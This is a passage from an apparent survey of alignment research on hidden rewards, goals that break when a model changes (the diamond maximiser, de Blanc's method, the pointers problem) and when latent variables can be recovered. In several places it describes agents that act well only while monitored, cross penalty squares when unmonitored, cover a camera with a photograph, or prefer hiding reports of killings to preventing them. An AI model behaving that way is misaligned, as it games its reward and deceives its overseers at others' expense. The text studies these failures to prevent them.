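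Parisi and colleagues compared five algorithms on grids of nine squares, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.2 for each monitored step. The second and third grids also had squares with a penalty of 10, and in the third the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off.

| How the algorithm handles unseen rewards | No penalties | Penalties | Penalties and a button |
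|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns nothing from those steps | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Values the two kinds of reward separately, then adds the values | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Values them separately, and chooses the environment action first | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Predicts them from rewards it has seen | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

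The first algorithm walked across the penalty squares when monitoring was off. The second learned to move sensibly only while monitored. On the third grid, the algorithm that added the values sometimes walked into a wall, because one value was highest for going down, the other was highest for going right, and their sum was highest for neither.

The successful algorithm keeps an average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each environment state and uses that average whether or not the monitor is on. Parisi and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, it must eventually be able to see the reward for every action in every environment state, and the monitor must show either the true reward or nothing. Learning still takes longer than with visible rewards, up to twice as long when the rewards are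 noisy.

### Rewards that never appear

The second condition fails if some rewards are never visible, because the agent then can't know which policy is best. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a different target, the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible. Suppose going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. If the agent can never see what going left earns, it goes up.

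The agent has to distinguish a reward that is permanently hidden from one that is just hard to see. It will stop looking too soon if it becomes pessimistic early, and will look forever if it stays optimistic. The algorithm uses two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, it assumes that rewards it has never seen have the lowest possible value. In "observe" episodes, it tries to see those rewards, and its incentive to try an action shrinks with each failed attempt.

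The algorithm does this by calculating an upper limit on the probability that an action will reveal its reward. After n failures this limit is 1 − e<sup>−β/n</sup>, where a larger β makes the algorithm keep trying the action for longer. With β = 3, the limit is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they become rare.

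Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on learning time in this framework. With high probability, the algorithm is within ε of the cautious target on all but a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to 1/ε<sup>3</sup> and to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a working monitor shows rewards only 5 per cent of the time, the limit is 20 times as high as when it always shows them. The researchers also show that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

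They compared the new algorithm with Directed-E<sup>2</sup>, the strongest earlier one. In River Swim, the agent has to swim against a current to reach a reward of 1 instead of settling for 0.1 nearby. Every reward was visible, and the new algorithm learned much faster. In Bottleneck, the agent has to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and several squares whose rewards it can never see. The new algorithm found the cautious policy even when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. With the monitor's behaviour specified in advance, it needed 30 per cent fewer steps. Across 48 benchmarks, it outperformed Directed-E<sup>2</sup> on 43 and about matched it on 5.

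Bottleneck is a favourable test of pessimism because the hidden squares have the worst possible reward, −10. If one of them had held a treasure, the algorithm would have avoided that square too. Directed-E<sup>2</sup> failed there because it kept its random first guesses about the hidden squares, and Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also learn to avoid them if it started with pessimistic guesses. Their algorithm counts visits to each state, so it works only in environments with few enough states to list.

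#### Guessing from similar cases

A neural network can handle larger environments by estimating unseen rewards from similar cases. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated plant-watering robot in a room where it could see its rewards only in the left half. It watered plants about equally well in both halves. The problem is formally unsolvable, because no observation rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot succeeded because both halves followed the same rule.

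When the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. It never saw the penalty, so nothing corrected the mistake.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried a more cautious method. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, repeatedly drew 10, and improved the policy according to whichever gave it the lowest score. This time the robot had seen both plants and cacti in the monitored half, and the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about 4 times per episode on average, though this varied widely between runs. With the cautious policy, it watered that kind about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more often. The method relies on disagreement among the models, so it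 would not prevent a mistake that all 500 shared.

### Reaching a goal without knowing it

An agent may also achieve a hidden goal without realising it. If the vault agent pastes a photograph over the camera and the diamond happens to stay, its goal is met, but it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being there. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes an agent that moves along a row of five positions and must reach either end and then return directly to the middle. Its sensor sometimes fails to report its position, so it can complete the task without observing that it has done so.

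Cifuentes proves that an agent that is good at enough goals of this kind must still know how its hidden environment works. The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose we want to know how often a certain action in state s leads to state s′. We let the agent choose whether to press A or B first. If it presses A, it succeeds if at most k of the next 1,000 uses of that action in s lead to s′. If it presses B, it succeeds if more than k do.

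A capable agent will favour the button with the better chance. If its preference switches from B to A at around k = 350, the probability is about 0.35. If the agent always makes the best choice, this estimate is off by at most about 0.02.

The method works even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first press, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, because the agent has no time limit and will eventually have used the action in s 1,000 times. The agent uses the knowledge that the proof recovers only to choose the first button.

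Cifuentes proves that a capable agent has this knowledge, but not that it could have learned it from experience. The result is therefore consistent with Kosoy's example, where an agent could learn nothing about which button was better. If every state looks the same, someone would have to build the knowledge in. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concern only its observations doesn't need to know the hidden environment at all.

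#### Deciding when to stop

An agent that can't see whether it has succeeded needs a rule for when to stop trying. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, proposes giving the agent an explicit "done" action and a satisfaction model, which estimates the probability, σ, that the goal has been met. The estimate is based on the agent's internal summary of its history, along with its latest action and observation. If the agent continues, it receives the ordinary reward, r. If it declares itself done, it receives

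σ × r + (1 − σ) × r<sub>min</sub>

where r<sub>min</sub> is a penalty for stopping too early.

Suppose the vault agent's task is to make sure the diamond is in place and then stop, with r = 1, r<sub>min</sub> = −10, and continuing worth 0. The agent should stop only if σ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. After guarding the vault without looking, σ is 0.9 and stopping is worth −0.1, so the agent continues. An image of the diamond raises σ to about 0.999 and the value of stopping to about 0.99. If the agent has pasted a photograph over the lens, σ is only 0.5 after the same image, and stopping is worth −4.5.

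Training the satisfaction model requires independent evidence of whether the goal was met. Murphy lists a label from the environment, an observable certificate of success, and hindsight. A fourth option is to add up the agent's probabilities for the hidden states that satisfy the goal, which assumes the designer has already specified those states. Murphy points out that the model can't be trained on its own outputs, because they would always match their targets and the model would learn nothing.

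## Carrying a goal from one model to another

An agent that has tied its goal to the right variable can lose that variable when its model improves. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and variables that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may contain no atoms as distinct objects, the inputs to its utility function may no longer exist.

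### The diamond maximiser

Arbital explores the problem through a diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is convenient because it has a short definition, carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

A designer might still be unable to write this goal, for either of two reasons. The first, which Arbital calls the unknown substrate, is not knowing what the world consists of. Carbon nuclei contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may contain something else, so a definition at any of these levels could rest on the wrong parts. The second is the unknown representation, in which the designer may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it in the agent's model.

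*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that finding atoms in a program that simulates atomic physics is very different from finding them in one that simulates quantum physics. The designer only has to decode the atomic program's format to find the atoms, but the quantum program has no basic objects that fit the description of an atom, however well the designer can read it.

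To isolate the substrate problem, Arbital describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build a version of AIXI that considers only models made of classical atoms, all stored in the same format. Each carbon atom is stored as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

The agent then sees experimental results that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. The agent can't do this, because none of its models contain nuclei. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will therefore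 try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

Allowing the agent to consider quantum models would not solve the problem. A quantum model contains no 6s for the utility function to count, so the function returns the same number whatever happens there. Suppose the agent gives quantum models a probability of 0.999999 and the giant atomic computer 0.000001. Turning a mountain into diamond has no effect on utility in the quantum models. Any action that might produce one extra diamond outside the giant computer has a higher expected utility, so the agent chooses its actions entirely on the basis of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

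People might not notice that an agent's goal has changed. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reports Stuart Armstrong's 2011 classification of these failures. If the agent can no longer understand the world, there is no danger, and if it can't influence what its goal now refers to, the danger is low. A completely scrambled goal that the agent can still pursue is very dangerous, but people may see that something has changed. Armstrong considers it most dangerous when the change of model adds a lot of noise to the goal, because that is difficult to detect.

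A crisis can happen without new physics. Arbital expects an agent to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about matter, and this could disconnect the goal from diamonds just as easily. A practical agent would also use several levels of description at once. It might treat an aeroplane as a pair of wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry, and its goal would have to refer to the same diamonds at every level.

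#### Where rebinding is easy and where it isn't

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems of varying difficulty. The easiest cases have a bridge law, a statement that connects a term in one theory to terms in another. The molecular theory of heat provides one for temperature, so the agent in de Blanc's example could keep its goal if it learned the law. Cases are harder when one state in the old model corresponds to many in the new one, as pain may correspond to different physical states in humans and chimpanzees.

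Even a simple bridge law can settle a question that the designer never considered. If the law defines carbon as any atom with six protons, carbon-14 counts, although it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. A goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond is a diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we describe people by their brain regions and mental abilities. We could know every relevant fact about chimpanzees and still disagree about how much to care about them.

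An agent that learned the concept of diamond from examples would also have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and examples labelled before the discovery of neutrons would not help it. A comment on Arbital's article objects that the problem is an artefact of the example. It argues that because diamond is so easy to define, designers are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand and define the goal inside it, which nobody expects to work for realistic goals. The objection is fair for hand-written models, but the carbon-14 problem remains for learned ones.

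### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes a way to build the bridge between two models automatically. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and that state determines the probabilities of the agent's observations. The designer has assigned a utility to every state of the old model, and the agent needs one for every state of the new model.

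The bridge is a map, φ, that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state t is the average utility of the old states it translates into:

U<sub>new</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>s</sub> φ(s | t) × U<sub>old</sub>(s)

To find φ, the method also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones. It adjusts both maps until each model reproduces the other's behavior as closely as possible. For example, the agent can translate its current state from the new model into the old one with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old model, and a translated state should lead to the same observations as the original.

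De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows when the approximation gives a low probability to something that is actually likely. The best pair of maps minimises the total

Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ ψT<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + D(A<sub>1</sub> ‖ A<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φT<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>ψ) + D(A<sub>0</sub> ‖ A<sub>1</sub>ψ)

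Here T<sup>x</sup> contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. The products are read from right to left, so ψT<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ is the detour through the old model.

#### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on a single example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers the corridor has five places.

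A simple search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs produced different maps, and de Blanc kept the best of ten. The table shows this map, the utilities it gives for de Blanc's goal, and the utilities it would give if the goal were to stand at the third place from the left.

| Place in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the old corridor | 1 | 2 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
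| Utility, if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility, if the goal was the third place | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The translation can't be perfect, because a model with four places can't exactly reproduce one with five. An agent that moves right from the new middle place always reaches place 4, but the detour through the old corridor gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36, place 5 about 0.50 and place 3 about 0.14.

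For the goal of standing at the right end, the method gives the answer that de Blanc considers most plausible. But this is an easy test, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. A map that matched the right end with anywhere else would predict the wrong observation and get a very bad score. The example is therefore weak evidence of how the method handles goals that depend on latent variables.

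The bottom row of the table is a harder test because the three inner places look the same. The method gives the middle place a value of about half and sends the agent to place 4. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent next to the right end, but if the designer wanted it two steps from the left end, it should stand in the middle. Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, and nothing in either model shows which one the designer meant.

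The method can also give an arbitrary answer when two states play the same role. Suppose a glass copy looks the same as the diamond in the vault and responds the same way to everything the agent can do. A map that swaps "the diamond is here" with "the copy is here" scores as well as one that doesn't. If the search returns the swapped map, the agent will protect the copy instead of the diamond.

The method handles misleading names well because De Blanc's criterion compares how the states behave. For Hibbard's program and its reversed version, a perfect score requires matching "true" for the hidden variable in one with "false" in the other.

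De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. Before switching the agent on, a designer could write the goal for one understandable model and use the method to translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. This would supply the separate utility functions that an agent with a mixture of models needs, although any arbitrary choices in a map would carry over into the utility function it produces.

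### When the variable is in a person's model

De Blanc's agent has access to both models, but an AI meant to help a person has only its own and usually has to infer the person's model from what the person says and does. *The Pointers Problem* studies this situation by treating the person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function over its latent variables. Posts still cite it, including *A Test Suite for Concepts* and *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, both from 2026.

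Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, just as they might want a spouse to be happy, and believing it would not be enough. But if there are no ghosts, the AI has nothing to make happy. Wentworth concludes that it is a kind of category mistake to ask whether a person's values are "actually satisfied" outside the person's own model.

An AI that relies on the person's estimates may learn the wrong goal. Suppose it learns what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. No one can inspect an entire world, so a mass killing in a distant country will appear in the pictures only if it reached the news. The person ranks worlds with such pictures low, so the AI may learn to prefer unreported killings to reported ones.

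In a hypothetical case, a killing will happen with probability 0.1 unless someone acts, and the news will report it. One policy reduces the probability to 0.05, and another leaves it at 0.1 but suppresses nine reports out of ten. If the person gives 0 to a world in which they see a killing in the news and 1 to any other, the first policy scores 0.95 on average and the second scores 0.99. Scoring by whether a killing happens gives 0.95 and 0.90, so the person's scoring wrongly favors hiding killings over preventing them.

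Asking the person to rank the AI's actions directly, without pictures, doesn't solve this. The person would have to predict everything an action leads to, using a model that may be inaccurate or unable to represent the action. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's world-model.

Watching what the person does is no better. Most people can't affect the happiness of a stranger on another continent, so someone who cares about the stranger and someone who doesn't may make exactly the same choices. Neither needs to think about the stranger, because an agent only has to compare things its actions might change. An AI that can affect more of the world may be able to affect the stranger, and would need to know whether the person it works for cares about them.

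*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) adds a result by Stuart Armstrong that makes this problem worse. A person who pursues a goal well behaves the same as one who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, and a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second interpretation. Armstrong concludes that the AI needs some prior knowledge of how people's behaviour relates to their values.

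#### The person's model or a better one

These cases lead Wentworth to what he calls the pointers problem, which is to determine which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. If an AI that hasn't solved this problem uses the person's model, its predictions will be as poor as the person's. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variable the person cares about.

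Demski's example of this is depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists believe that the symptoms reinforce one another and that there is no hidden condition. A model of five symptoms needs ten links if every pair is connected, but only five if one hidden cause produces them all. The hidden cause is therefore a useful simplification even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

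People who want to eliminate depression might be able to understand only the simple model, while an AI has only the detailed one. The AI could treat the symptoms more effectively than people can, but it has no variable for the thing they asked it to eliminate. If it adopted the simple model, it would lose this advantage. Convincing people that depression was cured would be even worse, because that would change only their estimate of depression.

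#### Errors in the AI's own model

Jacob Steinhardt raised a related worry about the AI's model earlier, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. An AI that learns a person's values from their behaviour treats those values as a latent variable, and it may infer them incorrectly even if it predicts the behaviour well. This can happen whenever the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the behaviour.

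Fitting a straight line to a curve shows why more data doesn't necessarily help. If y = x², the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 for data spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 for data spread evenly between 2 and 3. Each line fits its data fairly well, but neither slope is the true one.

Steinhardt describes a model that infers people's tastes from the drinks they buy but has no variable for the weather. People buy more cold drinks on warm days. The model might attribute this to another variable that correlates with warm weather, or conclude that people hardly care which drink they get. He suggests judging the inferred values by how well they predict behaviour in many situations, including ones that differ greatly from the training data. He admits it is not clear how to train for this, since the AI doesn't observe most of those situations.

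Wentworth considers his own problem more severe. Designers can improve the AI's model, but they can't choose the person's. Even if Steinhardt's test led the AI to a perfect account of someone's behaviour, that account might show that the person values the happiness of ghosts, and the AI would still have to decide what to do about that.

### Trusting a better model

Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail safely rather than use the best one available. He also finds it unclear why the person should want a translation, when they care about whether the AI keeps track of what they value.

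Demski therefore starts from the person's point of view. Someone who thinks of depression as a single condition can still believe that a psychiatrist recognises it better than they do. In the same way, they can believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression, even if the AI's model has no variable for it. The AI's estimates must be compared with the true value as the person understands it, because an AI that aimed to agree with the person's own estimates could succeed by misleading them.

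Suppose a person thinks that their own judgement of whether a friend is depressed is right 70 per cent of the time and that the AI's is right 95 per cent of the time. They consider both answers equally likely beforehand and expect the errors to be independent. If the AI says that the friend is depressed and the person's own judgement is that the friend is not, the probability of depression is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.89

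Demski proposes that an AI should maximise people's values using models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. People should then accept the AI's answer by their own standards.

The proposal avoids matching individual variables, but it depends on the person's figure of 95 per cent. People can check the AI on ordinary cases and may be able to inspect its design. Neither guarantees that the figure will hold for the unusual outcomes a powerful AI might bring about. Demski says the correlation must be robust but doesn't explain how to make sure it is.

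#### What to do about ghosts

Demski also argues that the ghost example is less troubling than it first appears. If ghosts don't exist, nobody has to make them happy. A person usually has some idea of how they would react to learning that ghosts don't exist, and an AI that understood the person well could take that into account.

The difficulty comes when people don't trust their own reaction. In Demski's version, people in a society believe they must be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives in order to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values and drop the explanation, abandon everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. They need help thinking the question through, and an AI that only predicted their first reaction might give them a bad answer.

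One commenter doubts that this would matter much in practice, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and would still guide them. Another points out that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also enjoy the smell or want to fit in, which suggests that some of what they valued in the ritual may survive without the ghosts. Both comments make a complete collapse of someone's values seem unlikely.

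### Fixing the goal before learning starts

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy considers the question important but not very new, because de Blanc had already posed a similar one. She thinks the main thing it leaves out is that people learn. A person has a range of hypotheses about the world rather than one fixed model, so the real task is to define a utility function that applies to all of them.

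Her solution begins with a simple, fixed model, which she calls the ontological model. For the diamond maximiser, it might contain only the number of diamonds in the world and a utility for each number. She deliberately leaves it vague about how the number changes, allowing a set of probabilities where an ordinary model would give exact ones, so many different worlds can fit it.

Every detailed hypothesis has an interpretation map, ι, from its states to those of the ontological model. If r is the utility function on the ontological model, the utility of a detailed state t is r(ι(t)). The method of counting diamonds would differ between a hypothesis about atoms and one about quarks. The map must also take every change over time in the detailed model to a change that the ontological model allows.

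The formula has the same form as de Blanc's, but each hypothesis already has a map, so the agent doesn't have to search for one after a discovery. The goal is therefore always defined, and no crisis occurs. The drawback is that the agent must fit everything it learns into the ontological model, even if that model was a bad starting point. For example, if the model required ghosts, the agent would have to find ghosts in every hypothesis.

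Someone also has to supply the maps. Two hypotheses could describe the same quarks but differ in whether carbon-14 counts as diamond. They would make identical predictions, so experience could never change the relative probabilities the agent initially gave them. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning when observation can't distinguish between hypotheses.

To transfer a goal from a person to an AI, Kosoy would give the AI the person's initial beliefs as well as their utility function. Running the AI would then make sense from the person's point of view. Although both would start from the same beliefs, she argues that the AI could do better than the person because it has different sensors and actions. These can include access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

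### Utilities for events

The diamond maximiser has difficulty because its utility function applies to complete descriptions of the world in terms of basic physics. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent doesn't need such a function. The agent can assign utilities directly to events it can think about, such as "the diamond is in the vault", without working out how they depend on atoms or quarks.

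The idea comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent has a collection of events that it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each event has a probability, P, and a desirability, U. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The desirability of an event therefore lies between the desirabilities of the different ways it could happen. The agent can always divide an event further, so there need not be any most detailed events. The agent doesn't need to know what the world ultimately consists of, and the framework treats both tables and quarks as things the agent infers from experience.

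Demski also uses it for goals that no program could evaluate from a complete description of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that searches the history of the world for a press will run forever if there isn't one. An agent that works with events needs only the probability that it will eventually press the button. If it starts with a probability of ½ for never pressing it, ¼ for pressing it on the first day, ⅛ for the second and so on, its expected utility is 0. This falls to about −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two.

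Kosoy, reviewing the essay, is not persuaded. She imagines choosing a computer program at random and pressing the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. The probability of a press on any particular day is computable, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is a famous uncomputable number. Demski later acknowledged combining several separate points. One can assign utilities to events and still require those utilities to be computable.

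#### Does this solve the ontology problem?

Kosoy accepts that the problem of changing ontologies is real but thinks the framework gives only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which events are expressed and how the agent revises their desirability as it learns. She also argues that the framework is unnecessary because another of her theories handles the problem with a utility function, though only for utility functions that meet a restrictive condition.

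The carbon-14 case supports her first point. Suppose an agent gives "there is a diamond" a desirability of 1. It then learns that a diamond could contain either ordinary carbon (probability 0.99) or carbon-14 (probability 0.01). The formula requires only that

0.99 × U(ordinary) + 0.01 × U(carbon-14) = 1

Giving both kinds of diamond a desirability of 1 satisfies this condition, but so does giving ordinary diamonds 2 and carbon-14 diamonds −98. The framework keeps the agent consistent after the agent divides an event, but it doesn't determine how the agent should value the parts.

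*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) defends the framework as suited to an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The paper proposes two requirements. Richness means that the agent can assign probabilities to everything it can think about, including its own actions. Austerity means that the theory doesn't ask the agent to evaluate events it considers impossible.

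Leonard Savage's decision theory fails both requirements. It gives no probabilities to the agent's own actions, and it requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including absurd ones such as a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework lets the agent leave out any assignment it considers impossible.

Austerity has a drawback when an ontology changes. An agent certain that the world contained only classical atoms would have left out every event involving nuclei. When it discovered nuclei, it would have no probabilities or desirabilities for those events, and the formula couldn't supply them because it only relates events the agent has already included. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim to have solved every problem for agents of this kind.

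### Who should decide on the translation

Demski points out that if a variable such as depression may exist only in people's models, it is up to them to decide what counts as a more accurate account of it. They might want the AI to track depression as they understand it, or to drop the concept and reduce suffering in some other way. On this view, designers shouldn't impose a general rule for translating goals, because the choice of rule also depends on what people value.

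If that is right, an AI can't learn the translation from facts alone. The post *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where information about people's values would come from if the training examples contain only answers to objective questions. One commenter's first reaction is that it would come from assuming that a true boundary exists. If so, the designers have decided cases like carbon-14 for everyone by making that assumption.

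However, much of a translation may not depend on anyone's values. Wentworth argues that aliens with a completely different model of the world could still recognise trees, because examining one tree tells them something about the others. A procedure that looked for patterns of this kind might find a match for "tree" and report an error for "ghost". It would then need people's preferences only where it reported an error or found several equally good matches. How many of the things people value could be matched this way depends on when two accurate models must share a variable, which work on natural latents tries to establish.

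## When two models must contain the same variable

As the loaded die example showed, two models can predict every observation equally well and still have different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with making this problem well known in his 1975 paper *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World*.

As a small example, a vault has two sensors, a camera and a scale, which each report "diamond" or "no diamond" once a day. In the first model, the diamond is there each day with probability 0.5, and each sensor is right with probability 0.9. The second model replaces the diamond variable with a control box that makes both sensors report "diamond" with probability 0.32, makes both report "no diamond" with probability 0.32, and otherwise leaves each sensor to report at random.

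| Camera and scale report | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, diamond | ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 | 0.32 + 0.36 × ¼ = 0.41 |
| Diamond, no diamond | ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.36 × ¼ = 0.09 |
| No diamond, diamond | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No diamond, no diamond | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Daily reports cannot favour either model, however many there are. If the sensors disagree, an agent with the first model thinks there is a 50% chance that the diamond is there, while an agent with the second is certain that the box did not interfere with the sensors. A goal about the diamond would not refer to anything in the second model.

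A third sensor of the same kind would not help, because the two models also make the same predictions about three sensors. Their predictions differ for four sensors, which all agree with probability 0.656 in the first model and 0.685 in the second. But an agent can fit the reports of any number of sensors without a diamond variable by letting each report depend directly on the others.

### Mixing independent factors

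A version of this problem arises in machine learning. Researchers often assume that a few hidden factors, such as the content of an image and the position of the objects in it, explain most of the variation in a set of images, and they train a network to recover these factors from unlabeled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that recovering the factors this way is impossible without further assumptions, even if the factors are independent.

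The simplest case has two factors, brightness b and position p, which each follow the standard bell curve. We can define two new factors by

u = (b + p)/√2 and v = (b − p)/√2.

The factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and b and p can be calculated from them. A model that generates images from u and v therefore predicts exactly the same images as one that uses b and p. But raising the brightness b by 1 now changes both u and v by about 0.71. An agent whose goal is to make u large could brighten the scene or move the object.

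Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that each new factor depends on every old one and the predictions stay the same. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result in 1999.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random starting point and the settings of a method mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. So even if training happens to produce the variable a designer wants, the designer may be unable to tell.

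The theorem does not rule out success with suitable assumptions. Locatello and colleagues argue that these must cover both the learning method, so that it settles on one solution, and the data, so that this solution is the true one. Hibbard's preference for short programs is an assumption about the learning method.

### What makes the variables recoverable

One old remedy is to assume that the observations are a linear mixture of factors that don't follow a bell curve. If b and p are spread evenly over a square, the mixture above rotates the square onto its corner. An extreme value of u then forces v to be close to zero, so u and v are not independent and the learner can reject them. But Locatello and colleagues' theorem also covers evenly spread factors, because a non-linear mixture can avoid this dependence.

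Other remedies use changes in the world. Suppose someone changes the brightness but not the position. If the learner is told that only one factor changed, it can reject u and v, since both of them changed. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys many results of this kind. In some, an intervention fixes a variable, in others it only shifts it, and often the learner isn't told which variable the intervention affected. Paired observations from before and after a change, or sequences over time, can serve the same purpose.

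An agent that acts can produce some of these changes itself, as Hibbard's agent did by switching its delusion box on and off. It may not need many. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that the number of interventions needed can grow with only the logarithm of the number of latent variables, even if each intervention affects several unknown variables at once. This is plausible because each intervention either affects a given variable or doesn't, so ten interventions allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different patterns, which could be enough to tell about a thousand variables apart. The paper's guarantee also holds for a finite amount of data, whereas much of this theory concerns what a learner could recover from unlimited data.

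Natural variation can replace deliberate interventions. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes systems in which the strength of causes varies with the context. If the contexts vary enough, and in one of them the latent variables have no influence on each other, the learner can recover the variables except for their order and scale. According to the survey, such results always require restrictions on what may change between contexts.

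"Up to order and scale" means that the learner finds the right set of variables but doesn't determine which is which or whether the sign of each is reversed. This leaves a designer with the problem of Hibbard's reversed program, in which the variable was present but "true" meant "false". The designer would still have to specify which variable represents the diamond and which of its values means that the diamond is there.

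#### Learning by comparison

Children can learn what distinguishes sharks from turtles by comparing them. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove theorems based on this idea. Their learner is given images with class labels, but not the hidden concepts each class involves. In one example, sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles involve "ocean" and "shell".

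Comparing two classes separates the concepts found in only one class from all the concepts in the other. Comparing the shark and the turtle separates "shell" from the shark's three concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other.

Separating those two requires more classes. Zheng and colleagues' condition, structural diversity, requires a group of classes for every concept. Exactly one class in the group must have the concept, and the other classes together must have every other concept. Adding a sleek sea fish that eats algae would meet the condition for "predator", because the turtle and this fish have "ocean", "shell" and "sleek body" between them, but neither is a predator.

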